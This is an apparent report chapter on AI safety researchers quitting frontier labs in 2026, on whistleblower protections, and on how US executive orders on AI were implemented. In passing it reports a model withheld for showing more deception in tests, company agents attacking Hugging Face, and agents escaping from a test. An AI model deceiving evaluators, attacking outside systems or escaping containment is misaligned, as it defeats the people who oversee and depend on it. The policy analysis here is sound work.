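Jacob Coxon said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he says he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave them up by leaving. He still owned part of OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason not to criticise that company.

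David Robinson's complaint is easier to check because it concerns how OpenAI works now. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 of its frontier releases and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

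Five days later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits he once played down the dangers so he could keep doing work he loved. He doesn't condemn people who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it also has to make "the next model easier to ship". If he is right, a safety researcher who stays may be helping the company develop AI faster.

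Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. It had just won more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, and he wrote that it lacked "time, and people like you". He therefore stands to benefit if people follow his advice, but he also offers them a way to leave a frontier company without giving up safety research.

### The case for staying

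Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply within hours. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He added that the risk from present models was low, but he worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce. Other researchers have also given high estimates. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI.

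If Hubinger is right about present models, the worst danger is still ahead, and someone with his skills could be most useful when it arrives. Safety researchers inside a company can study models that outsiders never see, and can sometimes stop a model from being released. Voice of Sikkim reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment and showed more deception in tests. The company might have released it if everyone worried enough to run those tests properly had already left.

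There is also some evidence that departures weaken the influence of those who remain. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. It also dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, The Next Web reports. But the Superalignment leaders may have left because they had already lost influence. One of them, Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

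The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. It is strange to hear people describe their employer's product this way and then go back to work. They are in real danger of falling into Hirschman's trap, because they can reason that if a model looks safe, there is no need to leave, and if it looks dangerous, the company needs its safety staff more than ever. Researchers who stay because they think the company needs them should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell someone who will remind them.

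Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which Anthropic let in as an evaluator in October. He gave up whatever say he had in Anthropic's decisions, but he can still work on the same problem for an organisation whose findings Anthropic can't veto.

### If someone else would do the work

Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Many people reason that if they quit, the company will hire someone else and nothing will change.

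Suppose a researcher who adds 100 units of progress a year resigns, and the company takes three months to find a replacement who is 90% as good. The replacement adds 67.5 units in the first year, so the company loses 32.5 units that year and 10 a year after that. The replacement may also have come from a rival, which then has a vacancy to fill, and so on until someone new enters the field. Apart from the delays, the field as a whole loses only the difference in output between the person who left and the newcomer.

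That difference is small where good applicants are plentiful, but they aren't plentiful in frontier AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how companies repeatedly pay to recruit from "the same small circle of people", and how departures interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. But AI may be making experienced staff easier to replace. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, says that models do more of the work every month.

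The same reasoning applies to safety work. If someone else could easily do Hubinger's job, his staying makes AI only slightly safer. Researchers need a reason to assume that they are replaceable when they make models more powerful but not when they make them safer. One possible reason is that a person with no worries about AI could probably do pretraining as well as Coxon, but might be a poor judge of whether a model is safe. On consequences alone, then, Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay.

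Complicity is a separate matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more damage. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning neglected the importance of George spending his own life on a project he condemns.

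Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000). So many aircraft bombed Dresden in 1945 that no single crew made much difference to the destruction, yet it would be absurd to say that no crew shared responsibility for it. Kutz holds people accountable for a joint wrong because they intentionally took part in it, whatever difference they made. Thompson rejected the "someone else would have done it" excuse on similar grounds.

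Replaceability is therefore not a full defence. But researchers are complicit only if the project is wrong, and that depends on whether a careful company raises or lowers the total risk. If Anthropic lowers it, its researchers are taking part in something dangerous but worthwhile. Replaceability also affects how much we can ask of people, because it is harder to insist that someone give up a career if leaving would achieve almost nothing.

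### Speaking together

A company can replace one researcher much more easily than several hundred. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between promising not to criticise it and risking their vested shares, a practice it dropped after press reports that May. The signers asked AI companies to:

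- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, later told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what its researchers could publish, and described a "chilling effect" on research into AI's risks.

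The letter of July 28, 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had many more signers and a different target. A copy of the list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatures, including those of Coxon and Hubinger. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder notes, they asked for a way to slow development but didn't say when to use it.

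Nate Soares thought the open letter's wording was much too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once, and its engineers wouldn't begin a statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that fewer people would have signed a stronger letter. The signers' comments support Mowshowitz. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls the industry's project "insane and suicidal". They could both sign a request for a way to slow AI development, but probably not a call to slow it now.

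The signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so it was hardly a protest against employers. Nobody threatened to quit if the companies didn't change course. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

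### What protects people who speak out

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct. The 2024 signers pointed out that this is little use when the most worrying conduct may be legal.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Frontier developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it monthly updates. But the law has some large holes:

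- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper or posts on social media.
- It sets a high bar for a catastrophic risk, so an employee worried about something like the Medicare breach might not meet it.

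Other employees in California are still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI whistleblowers in 2025, but Congress has not passed such a law. Anthropic's staff gained some federal protection when the company went public in November 2026, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That would help an employee who believed Anthropic had lied to investors about a danger, but not one who thought the company had described the danger accurately and was taking the risk anyway.

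Employers also have legitimate secrets. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Any company needs such rules, especially one trying to stop thieves from copying its models. But an employee with a real safety concern may have to handle sensitive material to prove it, so anyone in that position should see a lawyer before copying a document.

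### What followed from the resignations and the letter

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Leike's similar message in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and one from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Within days, Amodei had called for a slowdown and the heads of rival companies had backed him.

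It is tempting to give Coxon the credit, but a lot had happened before he resigned:

- In February and March, polls found majorities against new data centres for the first time.
- In July, OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, and company employees published their letter.
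- On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).
- On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came out in favour of voluntary slowing and binding rules.

Amodei had already signed the July letter, and when he called for a slowdown in September, he cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. He would probably have made that call without Coxon, though perhaps later and to a smaller audience. He did say he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Coxon's clearest direct effect was to prompt Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers to state their own views publicly in reply.

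The attention is harder to explain, since other people had said much the same thing with far less response. Lichtenberg suggests that the data-centre backlash had primed the public, and that an "availability cascade" then amplified the response. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for the process by which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True claims can spread this way as well as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

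Robinson's essay can't have caused OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company had announced the cancellation five days earlier. He may have influenced the decision from inside, but there is no public evidence that he did.

The July letter had a clearer effect on the language people use. The state lawmakers wrote of pacing the frontier, Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay, and on September 16 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to support industry efforts "to pace the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The letter's request, which was addressed to the US government, fared worse. Trump had dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes" two days before von der Leyen spoke.

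### Duties for those who stay and those who leave

Researchers owe the public an honest account of the risk wherever they work. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (2018) tells computing professionals to report signs of danger, and warns that careless reports can also do harm. Hubinger was careful to distinguish present models from future ones. Coxon made clear what he hadn't seen at Anthropic, but he was less careful when he wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some do, but Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who signed the July letter, thinks good outcomes are the most likely. People who write a company's official risk reports have a stricter duty, because outsiders usually can't check what the reports omit.

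Researchers also need to take care over what they publish. Szilard was right that some results mainly help people build something dangerous. Others mainly help outsiders judge or reduce a danger, and researchers should publish those even if they embarrass the company. Many results do both, such as a detailed account of how agents escaped from a test, which could help defenders and attackers alike. Computer-security researchers usually warn the people affected first, then publish after giving them time to repair the fault. AI researchers can do the same, and they still have a duty to take care over what they publish after leaving a company.

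Finally, researchers can refuse particular tasks. In 2018 Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees objected and some resigned, but refusal doesn't always work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged them in 2026 not to loosen limits on military AI. Alex Turner later resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He told Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that the people at Google best known for caring about these issues had largely failed to act.

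Refusing a task is usually a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it doesn't require a view about superintelligence. A researcher can refuse to meet a deadline by switching off a monitor, or refuse to sign a safety report that omits a bad result. The manager may find somebody else to do it, but that person will have good reason to ask why the first researcher refused.

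## How the first US executive orders on AI were judged, 2019 to January 2025

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted the US government to lead on pacing AI. By then, presidents had been trying to lead on AI for more than seven years, mostly through executive orders. Donald Trump signed two important ones in his first term, and Joe Biden signed a much longer one in 2023. Stanford University researchers checked line by line what federal agencies had done in response to all three, so the evidence is unusually detailed.

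### What an order can do

A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. The president can use it to make agencies publish plans, appoint officials, share data or start writing a rule, and to push them to spend more of their existing money and staff time on a new priority.

The last section of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), the first of the three, limited what the order could do. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", because only Congress can provide new money. The order also created no right enforceable in court, so people who thought an agency was ignoring it couldn't sue under it.

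Executive orders mostly can't bind private companies, because a president can put duties on them only by using a power that Congress has already granted, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act of 1950. Any later president can also cancel an order as easily as the first one signed it, and Biden's lasted less than 15 months.

### The American AI Initiative

Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019, to keep the United States ahead in AI. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority when they planned their budgets, and all agencies had to look for data they could share with researchers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had 180 days to write a memorandum on regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had 180 days to explain how they would follow it.

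Most experts who commented that week liked the priorities. William Carter called them "spot on" in *The American AI Initiative*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He added that they fitted perfectly with a report CSIS had published the year before, so he was partly judging the order by his own institution's advice. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) also welcomed the order and expected it to help American companies keep their lead.

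Critics usually complained about funding. Carter pointed out that the order provided none, and Brookings' *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order* predicted that it would probably "fall flat" without more. Paul Scharre, one of several experts quoted in the Center for a New American Security's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), warned against paying for AI research by cutting other science.

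This was slightly unfair, since a president can't appropriate money by order. But Trump could have asked Congress for more, as the Center for Data Innovation's director urged in The Washington Times (2019). Carter also thought the White House could redirect existing funds. If it could find $5 billion for a border wall without Congress, he wrote, it could find a few billion for AI.

Critics often compared the order with China's spending on AI, but disagreed about how much China was spending. Brookings wrote that China was committing $150 billion over ten years. In the National Security Institute's *NSI Experts Weigh In* (2019), the security executive Bryson Bort described a $5 billion fund meant to build an industry worth $150 billion. If Bort was right, Brookings had mistaken the industry's target size for China's budget.

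The order was also short on detail. Bryan Smith, a former budget director for the House intelligence committee, called it an impressive "plan for the plan". Carter doubted that the White House science office had enough influence to coordinate dozens of agencies, and Brookings noted that agencies have reasons to follow their own priorities instead of the president's. Kara Frederick of CNAS also found the order "slim on the details" but thought it was a useful signal of where the country should invest.

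Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, praised the order's plan to open up government data but criticised its "laissez-faire approach" for paying too little attention to misuse (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Sen. Warner on Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, 2019). He also said the order treated workers "almost as an after-thought".

The order's text supports him on workers. Its workforce section mainly told agencies to give AI priority within existing fellowship and service programmes, and offered nothing specific to people who might lose their jobs. Misuse is harder to judge from outside, because the order called for an action plan to protect America's advantage from hostile countries but allowed the government to classify all of it.

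### Forty-five duties and how many agencies met

Three years later, a Stanford team checked whether the doubts about implementation were justified. They published a white paper in December 2022, followed by a conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). They examined Order 13859 and two measures from 2020. Order 13960 directed agencies to use AI in a trustworthy way and to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The AI in Government Act, passed by Congress, called for guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and for a recognised category of federal AI jobs.

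The researchers read each text for instructions such as "shall publish" or "shall review". They counted 45 and noted which had deadlines. In October and November 2022 they searched agency websites, the government's AI.gov site and the wider web for public evidence that someone had carried out each instruction. When an instruction was vague, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

| Measure | Duties | Carried out | Not carried out | Could not be confirmed |
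|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

These counts follow from the paper's percentages. The conference version's table has the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" swapped, which makes Congress's Act look like the most successful of the three. Its text also lists 11 duties as carried out, but the percentages give 12. The commonly quoted summary, that agencies had verifiably met "fewer than 40 percent" of the duties, is true but makes their verified record look better than it was.

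For more than half of the duties, the researchers couldn't tell whether agencies had done the work. Agencies may have done some of it without announcing it. Officials finished some of the confirmed work very late. OMB published its memorandum on regulating AI in November 2020, about 16 months after it was due, and a report on cloud computing for researchers was about as late.

The Act of Congress did worst, as agencies had met none of the four duties for which it set deadlines. That is too few duties to prove much, but it is a reason to doubt that a law will succeed where an order fails. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, similarly found that the government still hadn't created the job category or issued the guidance on buying and using AI, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang,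 Suzgun and colleagues, 2025).

### Missing plans and missing inventories

Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two duties that applied to many agencies. The first was to publish a plan for regulating AI. Nobody would tell the researchers which agencies had to do this, so they worked out a likely list of 41. Five of these had published a plan. The 36 that hadn't included the Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security, which regulate areas including aircraft, cars and borders.

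The five plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that gave it some power over AI, more than 32 active collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, but its plan still counts as published.

The inventories were meant to show the public where the government used AI. Of the 220 agencies that might have had to publish one, 168 (76%) had no uses listed, either in their own inventory or in a parent department's. Some of them may have had no AI to report, but of 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using or trying AI, 23 (47%) also had nothing listed.

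Inventories that did exist left out important systems. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition service for travellers, even though the agency has a public website about it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no uses of AI, although the earlier study had found at least one. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, by contrast, listed 36 scientific uses, which are much less likely to be controversial.

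### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blamed a lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders. In 2020 fewer than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went to work for government, compared with about 60% who went into industry.

Vague instructions made this worse. Order 13859 defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which doesn't help an official decide whether a particular program counts. Order 13960 had a proper definition, but it was very broad, with exceptions for research and for AI built into common commercial products. It also left unclear whether an agency with no AI had to report that, and whether a bureau should file separately from its department. An agency with few experts had to settle these questions before it could start.

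The researchers also couldn't rule out that agencies had taken the inventories less seriously at first because of the order's timing. Trump signed Order 13960 in December 2020, after losing the election, and officials had little reason to hurry over instructions that the next president might cancel, though Biden kept the inventories.

After the white paper appeared, at least eight agencies published an inventory or explained that they had no uses to report. All but one were covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gives OMB more authority over the finances of the largest agencies. The researchers took this as a sign that the White House can get results when it pays attention. It may simply show that large agencies have more staff and dislike bad publicity.

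### Biden's 150 requirements

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, a few months after the first AI companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House. It covered safety, research, jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners counted 150 requirements in the order, and HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) found that more than 50 federal bodies were responsible for carrying them out. Twenty-one of the requirements concerned hiring AI specialists into government.

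The order also directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold the FRONTIER Act would later use. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests.

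The order's drafters seem to have learned from the earlier orders. It assigned responsibilities more clearly, and 108 of its requirements had deadlines, nearly all within a year. Stanford HAI suggested that the short deadlines might reflect the risk that a new president would revoke the order. Deadlines applied to 90% of the requirements on safety but only half of those on workers or privacy, so Warner's earlier complaint about workers still had some force. He was impressed by the new order's breadth but thought that much of it only scratched the surface, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Warner on President Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

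### White House claims and public evidence

Stanford's researchers published a tracker with a row for each requirement. Separate columns recorded what the White House said, what the responsible agency said and what outsiders could confirm. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if there was public evidence that it was complete, such as an official report or a working website, beyond a White House fact sheet. They marked it as in progress if the work was unfinished or had to continue.

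Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) gives the results after 90 days, and HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* gives them after 180 days. The White House said at both dates that agencies had completed everything due.

| | After 90 days (January 2024) | After 180 days (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Due, and complete according to the White House | 21 | 69 |
| Confirmed as complete | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
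| In progress | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| No conclusive evidence | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |

The White House and Stanford HAI gave different accounts of progress on the reporting duty for AI developers. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel developers to report. Stanford HAI marked the task as in progress, because the department hadn't said which companies had to comply and would have to keep collecting and checking the information. These accounts could both be accurate, since the government had started to demand reports but the public couldn't tell whether it had received any useful ones.

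Some of the secrecy was sensible. The Department of Homeland Security didn't publish details of how AI might endanger power stations and other critical infrastructure, since attackers could have used them. It is harder to see why the Department of Transportation didn't publish evidence that it had set up a working group on AI. The researchers found only the White House's statement about it.

So the gap in the table doesn't prove that the White House was lying. GAO's results were closer to the official account. Wang and colleagues report that GAO examined 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found all of them "fully implemented". GAO can ask agencies for records that Stanford's researchers couldn't see, but it checked far fewer requirements, and those were mostly matters the government could settle internally.

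Anyone quoting a completion rate for this order should explain what it measures. For the end of April 2024, all of these figures are defensible:

- 100% of the requirements due were complete, according to the White House.
- 87% of them were complete or in progress, according to Stanford.
- 71% of them were verifiably complete.
- 36% of all 150 requirements were verifiably complete, including some that weren't due yet.

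Stanford's 90-day update reported a "90 percent success rate" by counting the 19 of 21 requirements that were complete or in progress, while a stricter method gave 52%.

The tracker has no final figure, and its last progress update was on June 18, 2024. Based on the deadlines in Stanford's first analysis, about 33 more requirements fell due between late April and the end of October, and the tracker doesn't record how most of them turned out.

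### Chief AI officers with other jobs

In March 2024 OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which turned the order's general aims for the government's own use of AI into instructions. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and, within 180 days, either publish a plan for complying with the memorandum or declare that it didn't use the kinds of AI covered. The largest agencies also had to set up a board to oversee AI.

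Wang and colleagues checked public records for 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024, and interviewed some of the new officers. They paid special attention to 35 large agencies: the 24 covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees.

Of those 35 agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer. Only 80 of all 266 agencies had, though some small bureaus may have relied on their parent department's officer. Of the 80 officers, 71 already had another senior job, often running the agency's computer systems or data. Some told the researchers that this was practical, because they knew the agency and a small one might not need a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more need for a dedicated post, since they also had to answer questions from Congress and the press.

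Expertise was limited. Three of the 80 had a doctorate in computer science, and only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor. One officer told the researchers that even members of the council where the chief AI officers met knew too little about AI. A good manager can run an AI programme without a technical degree, but needs to know whose advice to trust.

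Agencies were clearly better at publishing these plans than the earlier ones. Within a month of the deadline, 30 of the 35 large agencies (86%) had published a plan or a declaration. Under Order 13859, only 12% had published a plan more than a year after the deadline. The two groups of agencies aren't identical, and a one-line declaration counted as a success only in the later study. The true improvement is therefore probably somewhat smaller, but these differences can't account for all of it.

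To judge what the plans contained, the researchers needed OMB's template, which wasn't public. They reconstructed it by looking for identical wording in different agencies' plans, then scored each plan on 18 points. The 42 plans did best on structure and worst on practice:

- 37 mentioned a board or similar body to oversee AI.
- 25 said the agency had written internal guidance on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.
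- 14 described safeguards for generative AI.
- 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

Keeping staff from pasting private records into a chatbot is harder than creating a committee, and the agencies had chosen very different ways to do it. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, while the State Department allowed generative AI but required a person to review all AI output.

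Funding was still a problem, as critics in 2019 had expected. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets, and the Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". The Defense Department asked for $435 million, while the other agencies that made requests sought an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officer.

### Completing tasks and leading

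Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) blamed poor results on a "leadership vacuum" and described meeting the requirements as only a means to responsible use of AI. Lawrence and colleagues later warned that if agencies started working towards completion rates, the rates would no longer measure whether they were ready for AI, a problem the Department of Energy had already demonstrated by publishing a plan with nothing in it.

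The researchers thought agencies needed senior people who would treat the requirements as a reason to plan. The Department of Health and Human Services already had such a plan when it filled in OMB's form, which is probably why its answers were so thorough. Someone also had to keep agencies across the government working towards the same goal. One agency can't decide what all the others should count as AI, and a chief AI officer with another full-time job can't do much about a department that won't cooperate.

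Although compliance had improved so much, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) repeated this advice, concluding that a "whole-of-government" approach still required senior leaders to secure consistent compliance across agencies. This resembles Paine's distinction between compliance and integrity in companies, except that a president has to lead hundreds of organisations with different jobs, usually for no more than eight years.

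The conclusion is reasonable, but the studies' counts can't prove it or show how much of the improvement came from better leadership. Between 2022 and 2024 the White House became more attentive, the instructions got clearer, Congress held hearings and Stanford published its trackers. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the first study was finishing, also made AI much more urgent for officials.

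### What the counts leave out

A count gives every requirement the same weight. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation, with 10 other agencies and 25 outside partners, launched a national programme to provide researchers with computing power. This counted as one completed requirement, as did far smaller tasks. Stanford's researchers acknowledged this problem from the start and published every row so that readers could apply their own weights.

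Completing a task may also change nothing. Biden's order gave agencies new powers to hire AI specialists, and a tracker can confirm that, but judging whether the powers worked would require counting the specialists hired and finding out what they did. After 90 days, Stanford HAI said that the full scale of the hiring drive was unknown. The tracker could also record that developers had to submit safety results, but not whether an official read them and noticed a danger.

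The counts are even further from measuring the effects that matter most to the public. The Federation of American Scientists argues that rules for government AI affect whether people experience it as a helpful tool or "an unaccountable gatekeeper". It gives the example of Medicare, where patients may suspect that AI is used to save money at the expense of their care. A good test of the rules would be how often the AI was wrong about a patient and how quickly someone corrected the error. None of the Stanford studies measured, or set out to measure, outcomes like these.

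Even the inventories are hard to interpret. According to the Digital Government Hub (2026), a 2026 Brookings study found that publicly reported uses of AI in government grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. Agencies were surely using more AI, but they had also become better at reporting it, and the total doesn't show how much of the growth came from each.

### What survived January 20, 2025

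Trump revoked Order 14110 on the day he returned to office. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* notes that Memorandum M-24-10 is no longer in force either. Stanford had released its paper on chief AI officers three days before Order 14110 was revoked, so the paper's recommendations concerned rules that would soon be withdrawn.

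Revoking an order doesn't undo the work agencies have finished. The reports remained, and people whom agencies had hired didn't automatically lose their jobs. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out the order, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Continuing duties were the most vulnerable to revocation. For example, developers' duty to report on their training runs and safety tests depended on an instruction that no longer existed. Such duties were also the hardest for Stanford to track, so the completion rate was least informative about them.

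The inventories began as an instruction in Trump's Order 13960 and lasted because Congress wrote them into law in 2022. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes the wider effort to adopt AI in government as a bipartisan priority, which must have helped. A new president can't cancel a legal duty by executive order, but agencies may still fail to carry it out, as they had largely ignored the Act of 2020.

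Biden's reporting duty for developers had no such protection. In June 2026, after Trump signed a new order on AI, Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026).

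## US executive action since January 2025 and how it has been judged

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". By "leadership" he meant being ahead of other countries. Over the next 20 months, the White House moved from removing rules to asking companies for early access to their models, and then to signing a safety pledge with them. None of its orders in that period required a developer to make a model safer.

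### Leadership as dominance

Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The order required agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and it required the White House to produce a plan within 180 days.

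The White House released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, about when it was due. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan treats winning the AI race as an economic and national security imperative. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure in America, and leadership in international diplomacy and security.

Under the plan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also to review its Biden-era investigations and orders, and to seek to change or drop any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, as the first result, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI wrote product reviews. According to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, the FTC had originally argued that businesses could use the tool to post fake reviews, but had not alleged that anyone had done so. Andrew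 Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had voted against the case.

The FTC's decision to drop its case against Rytr doesn't prove that it has stopped policing AI, because Rytr was a small company and the case was weak. Holland & Knight find that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about their products. This distinction matters for the 2026 accord because the accord consists entirely of public statements by companies.

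### The order against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a bill. An attempt to put the freeze into a defence bill also failed. In December Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order, giving as his reason a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", as Moriarty recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). The order's main instructions have had modest results:

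- **Lawsuits:** the Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general announced one in January 2026, and the department has since folded its work into a broader task force.
- **Money:** the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had to withhold leftover broadband funds from states with "onerous AI laws". About $21 billion was at stake, and in February 2026 states still didn't know what would happen to it.
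- **Consumer law:** the FTC had 90 days to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make companies alter an AI model's truthful outputs. It published a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, at least three months late. Moriarty finds no serious argument in it for overriding state law.
- **Legislation:** the White House had to recommend a federal law to replace conflicting state ones. The White House (2026) did so, but in July the recommendation was still only a proposal.

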